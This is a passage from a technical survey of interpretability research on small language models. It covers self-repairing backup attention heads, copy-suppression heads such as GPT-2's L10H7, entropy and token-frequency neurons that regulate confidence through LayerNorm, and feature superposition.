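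The paper includes a proof that some backups are invisible beforehand. Suppose the strength of the right answer is

q + (1 − q)b

where q is 1 while the main heads work and 0 once they are gone, and b is the backup's activation, normally 1. With q = 1 the result is 1 whatever b is. Ablating the backup therefore changes nothing, and its gradient, the rate at which the output changes with b, is zero. An irrelevant head with an activation of 1 would have an identical record on every one of these measures. Set q to 0 and the result is b, so the backup now carries the whole answer while the irrelevant head still carries nothing.

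Ranking heads by how much their effect grew after the three name movers were removed identified the eight backups with a ROC-AUC of 0.941. The best score computed on the intact model, a gradient-based estimate of each head's importance, reached 0.665. Ranking heads only by their effect after the removal gave 0.758, so most of the gain over the best intact-model score comes from subtracting each head's effect before the removal. The ranking is less accurate at the top than 0.941 suggests, with four of the eight backups among the first eight heads and six among the first 20.

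Two controls support the result. The first removed 16 other sets of three heads instead of the name movers, chosen because removing them did similar damage at similar depths, and recovery of the backups fell to 0.40. The second removed the name movers but held the backups' outputs at their original values. The logit difference then fell by a further 0.57, which means the backups' response had been offsetting part of the damage. Evidence from other kinds of heads is weaker. Growth correlated with measured repair in the expected direction in eleven of twelve tests on four types of head, but the average rank correlation across all twelve was only 0.12.

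### Whether the two accounts conflict

The formula in the dormancy proof is a case of the dose law. If q can take values between 0 and 1, the backup contributes 1 − q, a straight line with an own contribution of 1 and a slope of −1. At q = 1 the two terms cancel, so the backup is dormant in the sense of having no net effect, but it is already at work because its response to the main heads is the same at every q. The layer 24 neuron in the table behaves the same way, contributing almost nothing in the intact model and 0.10 once the core is neutral.

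Real backups in GPT-2 small are already partly active before any removal. They contribute 0.57 to the logit difference, and removing the name movers raises that to 1.68. The response also grows in steps as more name movers are removed, as it would if the backups responded in proportion. In the intact model, ranking heads by how closely their output strength varies with that of the name movers recovers the backups with a score of 0.93. This doesn't contradict the proof, which concerns measurements of one head at a time. However, removing the heads selected by this ranking reproduces the effect of removing the documented backups less closely than removing the heads selected by growth.

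The dose law leaves much of the backup behaviour unexplained. Two backups did not respond to the swap, and the five that did have small slopes, which add up to about 0.31 for a move from the untouched dose to the neutral one. Deleting the name movers raised the backups' contribution by 1.11. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the dose experiment altered two name movers instead of three and also counted indirect effects. But the gap is large, and a difference between the interventions may explain it. At dose 0 the name movers still write a blend of both names, so a head that responds to whether any name has been copied would behave almost the same way as before. Deletion removes that information too. The dose experiment therefore doesn't test for the kind of switch that could make a backup dormant.

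The two methods also favour different heads. The strongest counterweight in the name circuit is a head that normally opposes the answer, and opposes it less when the name movers' signal weakens. A score that rewards growing effects is not designed to find such a head. Much of the repair probably comes from the release of opposition that was already present, especially from the negative name mover, but some backups may also switch on.

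### Two estimates of LayerNorm's share

Rushing and Nanda put LayerNorm's role at possibly 30% of a removed head's direct effect, while Ahmad and colleagues put it at no more than 4.5% of the change in one later neuron's contribution. The estimates also differ in whether they use a single logit or a difference of logits.

The 4.5% comes from a neuron in Qwen. Its contribution on true statements rose by 6.94, from −2.86 with the core untouched to 4.08 at an extreme dose of −7. At that dose, LayerNorm multiplied everything by 0.89, which by itself would have changed −2.86 to about −2.55, a rise of roughly 0.31, or 4.5% of the total. Rescaling also can't turn a negative contribution into a positive one. At a dose of −1, the largest share in any of the three models checked was 0.6%.

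Ahmad and colleagues' intervention, however, replaces a signal instead of deleting it. At extreme doses the replacement is larger than the original, which tends to lengthen the residual stream, whereas deletion tends to shorten it. They say their check does not carry over to deletion, so it doesn't overturn the earlier estimate. *Conditional Co-Ablation* ran a check with deletion, holding LayerNorm's scaling at its original values. The documented backups kept about 80% of their growth, and the score for finding them rose from 0.941 to 0.983. On this task, rescaling seems to add some growth to heads in general but to contribute little to what distinguishes the backups.

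### A circuit with no sign of a backup

Some behaviours show no sign of a spare mechanism. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle studied how models choose between living and non-living nouns in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026). "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a person, whereas "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for something like a storm. In GPT-2 small and three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, they found circuits with a faithfulness of at least 85%. They then removed each circuit and searched the rest of the network for another. The best replacement had a faithfulness of 0.0004, on a scale where 1 is full recovery. When they removed only the 20 most important connections, the best replacement had a faithfulness of 0.056.

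This is good evidence that no compact set of the remaining connections can perform the task alone, but it is weaker evidence about backups of the IOI kind. Removing the 20 connections had already reduced the whole model's faithfulness to between 0.014 and 0.056, so there was little left for a second search to find. One of the highest-ranked connections runs from the input to the first MLP block, where information about the verb is already present, and cutting connections this early may deprive every later component of what it needs. The name movers, by contrast, act near the end of their circuit, and removing them leaves the information about the names available to other heads. The ablation also inserted activity from the opposite prompt, which actively favours the wrong kind of noun. Punzo and colleagues don't rule out redundancy spread across many connections or visible only under another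 measure.

### Why models repair themselves at all

Networks are normally trained with all their parts running, so it isn't obvious why a model should cope when some are missing. Dropout is the simplest explanation, though it can't be necessary, since the Chinchilla model that showed the Hydra effect was trained without it. Dropout randomly silences parts of a network during training, which favors networks with spares, and it was associated with extra frequencies in the addition network. It may still make backups stronger in GPT-2. Testing this would require two otherwise identical models, one trained with dropout and one without.

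Rushing and Nanda tentatively favour another explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, the residual stream holds a guess at the next token, and each layer reduces the error in that guess. Several heads can do the same job, and the earliest one to detect that the job is needed does it and signals that it is done. If that head is missing, the job still needs doing, and a later head does it.

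Rushing and Nanda offer several pieces of evidence for this hypothesis. Backup name movers copy names on ordinary text, so they are capable of the job even when they don't do it in IOI sentences. They also begin copying names when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Rushing and Nanda also added a head's output back into its own input. Some heads then contributed less, in proportion to the amount added, as they would if the output also signalled that the work was finished. Others contributed more, which the hypothesis doesn't predict so directly. Rushing and Nanda's impression that previous-token and induction heads are not repaired counts against the hypothesis as a general account. Circuits like the one for IOI also count against it, because their specialised heads depend on one another in sequence.

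Recovery from damaged input gives the hypothesis some indirect support. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small attention-only transformers only on undamaged number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. The networks could often still predict the next number when some earlier numbers were missing or wrong. In the first layer of a ten-layer network, restoring the original activity at a damaged position had about 20 times as much effect as doing so at an undamaged one. By the fourth or fifth layer, the undamaged positions mattered more, and the effect built up gradually in the residual stream. Disabling up to all eight heads in a single layer made little difference on average. This looks like refinement over many layers. But the rest of the sequence still determined the answer, so the networks were making up for missing evidence rather than a missing component.

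Refinement also predicts negative slopes. If the right value is T, the current guess is s, and a later component adds a fraction c of the gap between them, it adds cT − cs, which falls linearly as s rises. The component's own contribution, cT, should then favour the right answer. That fits the layer 24 neuron in the table. But the layer 31 neuron and the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues feature in the other three models oppose the right verdict even when the core is neutral, which looks more like damping the whole verdict than correcting it towards the truth.

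Brakes make sense if they help with calibration, which means giving answers probabilities that match how often they are right. Training heavily penalizes a language model's confident mistakes, and most text allows several continuations, so the model can benefit from components that hold back a strong prediction. These components hold back less when the prediction weakens, which looks like repair in an ablation experiment. The addition network's training did not reward such restraint. The evidence for this explanation is only circumstantial so far. Ahmad and colleagues measured margins, not calibration, so their results can't show whether the models would become overconfident without these neurons.

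## Attention heads that suppress copied words

The best-understood component that restrains a prediction is head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small (L10H7). It is one of the two negative name movers in the name circuit, along with L11H10, so it lowers the logit of the right name in IOI sentences. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found that most of the head's effect on ordinary web text comes from lowering the logits of words that earlier layers predict and that have already appeared in the text. They called this copy suppression.

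The prompt "All's fair in love and" should continue with "war", but components before layer 10 raise the logit of "love". At the position of "and", attention head L10H7 attends back to "love" and adds a vector to the residual stream that lowers the logit of "love". Suppose "love" had a logit of 12 and "war" a logit of 11, and the head subtracts 2 from "love". "War" now leads by 1, although the head did not raise its logit. With L10H7 ablated, the model predicts "love". Similarly, after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe", the head lowers the logit of "Adobe", which helps the correct word, "passwords".

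### The two matrices behind the behaviour

Let x be the residual stream at the current position and y the residual stream at an earlier one. An attention head gives the earlier position the score

xᵀ W_QK y

where W_QK is the head's query-key matrix, and it converts the scores for all positions into attention weights that add up to 1. It then adds W_OV y, multiplied by the attention weight, to the current position. W_OV is the output-value matrix.

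Let u_t be the direction that the output matrix assigns to token t. If the model favors "love" as the next token by layer 10, then x has a large component along u_love. At the earlier position, y contains a different vector, e_love, which represents the word the model read there. Copy suppression therefore needs a W_QK that gives a high score when x contains u_love and y contains e_love, and a W_OV that maps e_love to a vector pointing away from u_love.

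McDougall and colleagues checked both conditions for every token in the vocabulary, using the output of the first MLP block as e. When the query was a token's output direction, that token received the highest score of all possible earlier tokens in 95.7% of cases. In 84.7% of cases, a token passed through W_OV was among the ten tokens whose logits fell most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the".

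GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, so the head might have been matching a word with itself. Researchers tested this by replacing the query u_love with e_love, as if "love" were the current word instead of the predicted one. The match became much weaker, which suggests that the head responds to predictions.

### How much of the head this explains

The weights show only what the head could do, so McDougall and colleagues checked how often it does this in practice. They sampled from the 5% of next-token predictions where the head had the greatest effect. These predictions accounted for half of the head's total benefit. In 80% of the sample, all three steps were visible: a word from the context was among the model's ten most likely predictions before layer 10, was one of the two words the head attended to most, and was among the ten words the head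 lowered most.

They then deleted everything the head does except copy suppression. For each position, they kept only the information coming from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the rest with its average. From what remained, they kept only the part that lowered the logit of the attended token itself. They measured the damage by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and calculated

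share explained = 1 − (divergence after this ablation) / (divergence after mean-ablating the head)

Applying both restrictions preserved 76.9% of the head's effect, and 88.1% on the 1% of predictions where the head mattered most. Restricting only where the information came from preserved 95.2%, and restricting only what the head wrote preserved 81.1%. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from the head's influence on tokens other than the one it attends to. These are often closely related tokens, such as "prison" when the head attends to "prisons", and the head suppresses them too.

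The 76.9% figure is high for a component of a language model, but it depends on the measure. It is 82% when measured by the average change in loss, but only 45% by the absolute change, where gains and losses can't cancel. These ablations also preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads, though none scored as high as L10H7.

The ablation above left the head's real attention pattern in place, so it showed that the head attends to predicted words but not that the prediction causes the attention. McDougall and colleagues tested this by recalculating the attention using only the predicted tokens' output directions, which recovered 25% of the head's effect. They raised this to 61% by including related words and fitting two adjustable numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Something else in the residual stream must also affect the head's attention, and in a companion post,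 *All's Fair in Love and Love*, they call their poor understanding of it the project's main limitation.

### Why a useful head can look harmful

A language model's loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose a model gives a copied word a probability of 0.95 and one alternative 0.05, but the copied word is right only 80% of the time. The average loss is 0.64. Lowering the copied word's logit by 1.56 changes the probabilities to 0.80 and 0.20. This raises the loss by 0.17 when the copied word is right and lowers it by 1.39 when it is wrong, so the average falls to 0.50.

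L10H7 seems to involve a similar trade-off. McDougall and colleagues found that it harms almost as many predictions as it helps, yet lowers the loss on average. It also stood out among the model's heads for flattening the output distribution and reducing overconfidence. Entropy neurons affect confidence too, but they hardly change the ranking of tokens, whereas L10H7 lowers the logits of particular words.

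In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the correct answer is always a name copied from earlier in the sentence. When that name is Mary, the name mover heads raise its logit, while L10H7 attends to Mary and lowers the logit. Because copying is always correct in this task, it can show only where suppression hurts predictions, not where it helps.

On other prompts, the same head appears to recall facts. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". The model usually repeats the false answer, and gave the true one on only 412 of 10,000 prompts. Multiplying the attention from L10H7 and L11H10 to the false answer by ten raised that number to 5,274. Earlier work had classed these as factual recall heads because of such results.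 But when the first sentence gave the true answer instead, multiplying the heads' attention to it by ten reduced the rate of true answers to below 70%, so the heads suppress what the model is about to copy whether or not it is true.

In a repeated sequence of random tokens, L10H7 also suppresses the token that an induction head would promote, and does so more strongly than any other head in GPT-2 small. This task doesn't involve names or facts, so the mechanism is unlikely to be specific to IOI.

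### What happens when the name movers are gone

Copy suppression produces self-repair in the same way as erasure by late neurons. In an IOI sentence, the two main name movers contribute most to L10H7 attending more to Mary than to John. Ablating them weakens the prediction of Mary, so L10H7 attends to Mary less and reduces the Mary logit by less.

McDougall and colleagues ablated all three name movers and measured each later component's contribution to the logit difference before (x) and after (y) the ablation. They calculated a component's share of the self-repair by dividing its y − x by the sum of y − x over all later components. L10H7 and L11H10 together accounted for 39% of the self-repair. Gupta and colleagues found that the share was about a third in GPT-2 XL.

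Most of the remaining 61% needs another explanation, and the backup heads provide part of it. They respond to the name movers in the opposite way to L10H7. When the name movers copy a name, the backup heads attend to it less. When the name movers are gone, the backup heads attend to it more and copy it themselves. McDougall and colleagues found these relationships in the weights, and Ahmad and colleagues later found supporting evidence across the circuit's ten later heads. Heads whose query weights aligned better with the name movers' output tended to respond more strongly to the name movers (rank correlation 0.82), while key and value weights showed no such pattern. This suggests that the name movers affect later heads mainly by changing where they attend.

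What the backup heads respond to is still unclear. McDougall and colleagues removed Mary's output direction from these heads' input, and most of the heads behaved much as before, so they seem to respond to something other than the prediction itself. Even for L10H7, the part of the name movers' output perpendicular to Mary's direction mattered slightly more than the part along it.

The suppressing heads also compensate for each other. Once L10H7 has lowered a word's logit, L11H10 has less to suppress, so ablating L10H7 makes L11H10 suppress more. This interaction accounts for up to half of L10H7's indirect effect on the loss.

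### When suppression develops in training

McDougall and colleagues proposed three reasons why training might produce such heads. The heads might curb overconfidence in general, correct crude copying by earlier heads, or cancel a model's tendency to repeat the current word when it uses one matrix for both input and output. The third reason can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia models use separate matrices and still show copy suppression, though more weakly.

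Saved copies of a model from different stages of training can be used to test the second idea. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) followed the IOI task through the training of Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Early on, all three went through a period of ranking the repeated name, John, above the right one. At its worst point, the 160M model ranked the right name higher in only 32% of sentences, although its general language modelling was improving throughout. A set of heads was copying the repeated name, and replacing their output with an average improved the logit difference by 0.80.

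At that point, the head that later does most to suppress John was almost inactive, giving the second "John" less than 1% of its attention. A thousand training steps later the figure was 85%, and performance was recovering. Dahiya and Blondin then copied this head's parameters from the finished model into the early one, leaving everything else unchanged. The logit difference rose from −0.75 to 0.85, about 35% of the way to its final value. In the two larger models, the same change closed 68% and 41% of the gap. The early network must therefore already have contained much of the signal the mature head responds to.

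This order fits the idea that suppression develops to correct copying, but doesn't establish it. Suppression may become useful only once there is something to suppress, or the training data may teach copying first. Dahiya and Blondin note that distinguishing these explanations would require changing the data or interfering with copying during training. Unlike L10H7, the Pythia heads lower the wrong name's score and so help with IOI. Their attention and output look like copy suppression, but those measurements alone don't show that a prediction of "John" activates them.

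Copy suppression can also appear in a toy network. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), small transformers that sort lists of numbers sometimes develop one head that copies tokens and another that attends to the same tokens and suppresses them. Unlike L10H7, the suppressing head can't respond to the copying head's output, because the two heads run in parallel. It seems to make small corrections to that output.

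### Evidence from larger and newer models

The evidence for copy suppression is weaker in larger models. In GPT-2 Medium, the weight test for attention to predicted tokens identified two of the three heads whose output counts most against the correct name in IOI. McDougall and colleagues also found heads in Llama models whose output-value matrices tend to reverse their input, but they found no head in a larger model that fit the simple account as well as L10H7.

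Campregher and colleagues extended the "Redefine" experiment to three heads in Pythia-6.9B. As before, strengthening the heads suppressed true answers as well as false ones, and the model often produced "the" or "also" instead. Some influential heads were also much more specialised. One strongly suppressed copied answers about places and languages but had little effect on answers about organisations. A larger model may therefore divide among several heads the suppression that L10H7 performs for most of the vocabulary, which would help explain why no single head shows the behaviour as clearly. However, the two models are unrelated, so differences other than size could also explain the result.

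Studies of more recent models have found heads that make specific words less likely, but the prompts contained a negation or an instruction that could explain the effect. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) identified five heads in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 that help turn the model away from its original answer when the prompt contains a negation. Replacing these heads' outputs with their outputs on the prompt without the negation undid 21.4% of the shift, compared with 2.1% for random sets of heads. For one head, replacing only what it read from answer tokens made the original answer more likely and the alternative less likely, which resembles copy suppression. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) tested how heads in Llama 3 8B affect the logit of a word the model was told to avoid. Most of the thousand or so heads had almost no effect, while a few changed the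 logit by up to 4 in either direction.

A negative contribution is weak evidence of a dedicated suppressor, because thousands of components push against every token. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) added up the negative contributions to a token that had narrowly lost to another. In every model, the balance of negative and positive contributions was almost the same as for a competing token, and removing the eight most negative components raised both tokens by similar amounts. To show that the Gemma or Llama heads perform copy suppression, researchers would have to vary how strongly the model predicts a word while keeping the prompt fixed, and check that the heads' attention to that word rises and falls with the strength of the prediction.

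## Neurons that change a model's confidence but not its answer

Whereas L10H7 lowers the logits of particular words, entropy neurons in the last MLP block shrink the gaps between all the logits. This brings the probabilities closer together but hardly changes the ranking of the tokens. Entropy is −Σ p ln p, where p is each token's probability. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely.

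Earlier studies of GPT-2 noticed these neurons because their output weights are unusually large yet barely affect the logits. GPT-2 was trained with weight decay, which penalises large weights, so the neurons must lower the loss in some other way. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) explained how in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*.

### Length that the output matrix ignores

The last matrix in GPT-2 small, the unembedding matrix, turns the 768 numbers of the residual stream into 50,257 logits. Although it has far more outputs than inputs, about a dozen directions in the stream have almost no effect on the logits. Stolfo and colleagues found this from the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it scales each of 768 perpendicular directions and drop sharply to nearly zero around the 755th. They call these directions the effective null space, and the six entropy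 neurons they studied write almost exclusively into it.

A neuron that writes to the unembedding matrix's null space still affects the output, because LayerNorm divides the stream by its size before the matrix is applied. Suppose the stream has a length of 30, none of it in the null space, and gives three candidate tokens logits of 5, 3 and 1. An entropy neuron then adds a vector of length 40 inside the null space. The two parts are at right angles, so the new length is √(30² + 40²) = 50. The added vector doesn't contribute to the logits directly, but LayerNorm now divides by 50 instead of 30, which multiplies every logit by 0.6.

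| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5.0 | 0.867 | 3.0 | 0.718 |
| B | 3.0 | 0.117 | 1.8 | 0.216 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.016 | 0.6 | 0.065 |

The tokens stay in the same order, but the entropy rises from 0.44 to 0.75. The trade-off is the same as for L10H7. The change raises the loss by 0.19 if A is the right token and lowers it by 1.41 if C is. A neuron can also sharpen the distribution by writing in the opposite direction to the stream's existing component in the null space, which shortens the stream.

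### Recognising an entropy neuron

One diagnostic uses only the weights. Let w be a neuron's output vector and u_t the direction that the unembedding matrix assigns to token t. Then

LogitVar(w) = variance over all tokens t of (u_t · w) / (|u_t| |w|)

A neuron that promotes a few particular tokens has a high variance in its effects across the logits. An entropy neuron has a very low variance because it adds nearly the same amount to every logit, which barely affects the probabilities.

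The other diagnostic is an experiment. Stolfo and colleagues fixed a neuron's activation at its average and measured how much the loss changed, in absolute terms, across 25,600 tokens of web text. They then repeated the ablation with the LayerNorm scale frozen at its original value, and calculated

LayerNorm's share = 1 − (change in loss with the scale frozen) / (change in loss with the scale free)

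In the example above, removing the neuron while still dividing by 50 leaves the logits at 3.0, 1.8 and 0.6, so the share is 1. Freezing the scale made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 small, but it removed much of the effect of the six entropy neurons, and in some cases nearly all of it. The usual calculation of direct effects also holds the scale fixed, so it largely misses these neurons' effect.

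Stolfo and colleagues found the same kind of neuron in GPT-2 Medium, two Pythia models, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. LayerNorm accounted for about 80% of the neurons' effect in GPT-2 small, Phi-2 and Llama 2, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma, where the neurons evidently have effects beyond rescaling.

Dropout may be one reason for the variation. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia-160M that differed only in whether training used dropout. The version with dropout had lower singular values, especially among the smallest ten or so, and hence a more pronounced null space. They compared only the matrices, so it is still a guess that dropout also produces more entropy neurons. Comparing the same two models could also test whether dropout strengthens backup heads.

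Large output weights don't reliably identify these neurons either. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) found neurons in Llama-3-8B that write mostly into the null space and have a low LogitVar, but have smaller output weights than other neurons.

### Taking LayerNorm away

If entropy neurons work through LayerNorm, they should stop working without it. Baroni and colleagues tested this on their fine-tuned copies of GPT-2, which divide by a constant instead of the residual stream's actual size. In GPT-2 Medium, the same three neurons rank as the top entropy neurons, judged by their weights, before and after the change. Ablating all three in the original model lowers the entropy by a little over 3% and changes the loss by only 0.1%. Ablating them in the copy without LayerNorm changes neither. They still have large weights pointing into the null space, but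 they can't affect the output.

The copy is also overconfident. Its average entropy is 2.53, compared with 2.86 for the original, and its calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) is 0.034, up from about 0.019. The disabled neurons don't account for all of this, since the original model lost only about 3% of its entropy without its top three, while the copy has about 12% less. In GPT-2 small, Baroni and colleagues ablated the top three entropy neurons in a control model that was fine-tuned in the same way but kept LayerNorm. Its entropy then matched that of the copy without LayerNorm, but the losses still differed by 0.06.

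GPT-2 XL fits the account less well. Ablating its top three neurons moved confidence in the opposite direction from that seen in the smaller models, and removing LayerNorm lowered its entropy only from 2.396 to 2.381. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered it more, to 2.358.

### Neurons that act through token frequencies

When a model can't use the context to predict the next token, its best prediction is to give each token a probability equal to its overall frequency in text. This is better than treating all tokens as equally likely, because some are far more common than others. Stolfo and colleagues studied this in Pythia-410M, whose training data is public, so they could count the frequencies. Over 10,000 tokens, the model's predictions tended to be closer to these frequencies when their entropy was higher.

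Stolfo and colleagues looked for neurons that control this distance directly. The logarithm of each token's frequency, minus the average over the vocabulary, gives a list of numbers that defines a direction in the space of logits. Moving along it raises common tokens and lowers rare ones. If one token is 1,000 times as common as another, adding 0.1 times this list to the logits doubles the common token's odds against the rare one. To find neurons that act through this direction, the researchers ablated each neuron, restored the logits' original component along the direction, and checked how much of the change in loss disappeared. They call the neurons that lost a large part of their effect token-frequency neurons. In GPT-2 small and Pythia-1B, the strongest lost about 60% of their effect.

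One of them, neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia-410M, moves predictions closer to the overall token frequencies by making common tokens less likely and rare ones more likely. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that this happens because the model tends to predict common tokens more often than their frequency warrants.

Unlike rescaling, a shift along this direction affects tokens differently, so it can change which one ranks first when two are close. In Pythia-1B, token-frequency neurons changed how far the model's predictions were from the overall token frequencies about as much as entropy neurons did, but in GPT-2 small the entropy neurons had a much larger effect.

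Later work has focused on rare tokens. *Emergent Specialization* (2025) studies how neurons in the last MLP layer come to specialise in rare tokens during training. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) reports a group of neurons with outsized influence on rare tokens, and no equivalent group for common ones. These neurons are scattered through the network but tend to activate together.

### Hedging on repeated text

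Repeated text is a good place to look for hedging. Once a passage begins to repeat, induction heads can predict each next token from the passage's first appearance, and the model becomes very confident. Its predictions are usually right, but the repetition can stop at any point.

Stolfo and colleagues took 100 tokens of web text, repeated them once, and compared GPT-2 small's behaviour on the two halves. Loss and entropy both fell sharply in the second half. The activations of four of the six entropy neurons also changed substantially, and entropy neurons changed more than almost any others in the last layer. They then capped individual neurons' activations at their first-half averages. Capping neuron 2378 cut the entropy by up to 70%, so this neuron had been making the model much less certain. Capping two of the others slightly raised the entropy, so not every entropy neuron makes the model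 less certain.

The effect is smaller in natural text. In 1,000 web passages that contained a repeated six-token phrase, suppressing neuron 2378 reduced the entropy by up to 20%. Neuron 2870 has a narrower role and is most active on the first few tokens of a repetition, when copying is most likely to be wrong. For example, if "Mr. Smith" has already appeared, a later "Mr." might be followed by "Smith" or by another name.

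Neuron 2378 also acts on text in general. Keeping its activation low slightly improves predictions that were already right and worsens those that were confidently wrong. In one passage, the model wrongly predicts "otherapy" after "Mes" with high confidence. The neuron is active there and reduces the loss. The strongest entropy neuron in Llama 2 7B shows the same trade-off.

Induction heads help activate the neurons that limit the model's confidence on repeated text. When Stolfo and colleagues switched off the most important head by making it attend only to the first token, neuron 2378's average activation during repetition fell from about 9 to about 4. When they instead replaced the head's output with its average over repeated text, the activation fell only to about 8. That average doesn't identify the next token, so the neuron seems to respond mainly to a general signal that the text is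 repeating. Adding the same average during the first half of the text, before the repetition, had little effect, which suggests that the neuron also needs some other signal. For five of the six neurons, the induction heads' direct contribution was weak and often lowered their activation. Later MLP blocks and a head in the last layer probably relay the signal.

Token-frequency neurons can increase or reduce this hedging. In Pythia-410M, neuron 417 raises entropy on ordinary predictions that are correct but lowers it on repeated text. Its output favours rare tokens in both cases. One possible explanation is that favouring rare tokens flattens the distribution when a common token is the most likely and sharpens it when a rarer one is.

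### Answers taken from the prompt

Many applications have a model answer from retrieved documents, which also involves copying. In *INTRYGUE*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) looked for the same interaction between induction heads and entropy neurons in this setting. They selected correct answers to questions about a passage during which the induction heads were especially active, then ablated the five strongest induction heads. Loss and entropy rose more than after ablating five random heads. The same ablation also made the entropy neurons less active in all three models tested, and ablating the entropy neurons lowered entropy. Copying from the document therefore makes the model more certain overall, and the entropy neurons partly offset this increase.

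Software that treats high entropy as a warning of a made-up answer may therefore flag well-supported answers too. Kuleshova and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying the entropy by a measure of how inactive the induction heads were. On one question-answering dataset, the corrected score separated made-up from supported answers better than the highest entropy in the response did, with a ROC-AUC of 0.72 against 0.65 for Llama 2 7B and 0.73 against 0.62 for the 13B version. The improvement is only weak evidence about entropy neurons, because the inactivity measure by itself scored between 0.67 and 0.73 in four settings. It could have helped because unsupported answers involve less copying.

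Tighidet and colleagues gave models prompts that contradict what they learned in training, such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". Phi-1.5 normally answers "English", but it answered "Japanese" after they ablated 12 entropy neurons. They conclude that entropy neurons inhibit copying from the context.

Such reversals are rare. When entropy neurons were ablated in Phi-1.5, only 0.4% of the answers that had matched its stored knowledge switched to the context's version, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. The effect was clearer for answers that had matched neither source, of which 2.5% switched to the context's version, compared with 0.3% for random neurons. In Phi-1.5, Llama-3-8B and GPT-2, ablating entropy neurons changed the source of the answer more often than ablating about 99% of random sets did. For Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B, the figures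 were only about 91% and 92%.

Rescaling alone also can't explain the changed answers, at least in Llama-3. Its version of LayerNorm only multiplies, so changing the divisor scales all the logits equally and leaves the top-ranked token the same. Tighidet and colleagues always took the top-ranked token, and only this normalisation and the output matrix follow the last MLP block. The ablated neurons must therefore have affected particular logits directly. They may oppose copying both directly and through LayerNorm, so the result is a poor test of what entropy neurons do through LayerNorm.

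### Confidence after instruction training

Training a pretrained model to follow instructions tends to make it more confident. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), this training lowered the entropy of a Qwen model's answers on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 0.430 to 0.131. Accuracy did not improve consistently across models and tests. On one science test, a Llama model's entropy fell but its accuracy stayed at 82.2%. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) found that two code models became more certain of programs that fail. One of them also became more certain of working programs by a similar amount, so its confidence was hardly any better at indicating which programs worked.

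In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) conclude that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence between base and instruction-trained models. To test whether training had weakened these neurons, they took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest output weights in Llama and Mistral models and selected the ten with the lowest LogitVar. The base and instruction-trained versions had largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar weight statistics.

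That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Comparing the weights shows that instruction training did not replace or resize these neurons, but it can't rule out that they became less active. Selecting neurons by size could also have missed small entropy neurons like those in Llama-3-8B. A more direct test would compare the neurons' activations in the two versions on the same text, then ablate the neurons in both.

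### Why the addition network has no use for them

Training on modular addition does not favour less confident predictions, because the inputs fully determine the answer. Once the right answer has the highest logit, scaling all the logits up always lowers the loss, and scaling them down always raises it. The addition network reaches that point early on its training pairs, and its errors on unseen pairs never enter the training loss. A neuron that flattened the output distribution would therefore raise the training loss, and weight decay would also penalise its large weights.

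Adding the LayerNorm that this network lacks would supply the mechanism but still not a reason to use it.

Token-frequency neurons have no direction to act along in the toy network. Each of the 113 answers is correct for exactly 113 of the 12,769 pairs, so every answer's log frequency equals the average, and the frequency direction is a vector of zeros.

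## Rare and weak features

In modular addition every number is equally common, but in natural text some concepts are far more common than others. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) notes that concept frequencies in natural data follow power laws. The best-known is Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item occurs 1/n times as often as the most common one. If a million concepts followed this law exactly, the rarest 900,000 would make up 16% of all occurrences, though each would make up at most one in 1.4 million.

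Learning any one rare pattern barely lowers a language model's average loss, but learning many can lower it a great deal. Suppose a pattern applies to one token in a million, and knowing it raises the right token's probability from 0.5% to 74%. This lowers the loss on that token by 5 nats, but the average loss by only 0.000005 nats. Learning 200,000 such patterns would lower the average loss by 1 nat.

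### More features than dimensions

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, such as being written in French. Researchers usually model it as a direction in activation space. The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so it has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another. According to the superposition hypothesis, models represent many more features than this by letting their directions overlap. In the usual mathematical description, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) review in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, the activation vector is

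h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

where fᵢ is the value of feature i (zero when it is absent) and wᵢ is its direction. If two directions overlap, reading one feature also picks up some of the other, which is called interference.

Interference does little harm when features are rarely active together. Suppose two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single dimension, so that h = f₁ − f₂. A ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, recovers the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). This fails only when both are active, which happens on one input in 10,000 if each is independently active on 1% of inputs. By contrast, Shi and colleagues report that a purely linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are. They also report that in theoretical models of larger layers, the width needed depends mainly on how many features are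 active at once, not on how many exist. Rarity therefore makes superposition worthwhile. The addition network needed only ten directions in the output of its 512 neurons, so it had enough dimensions without superposition.

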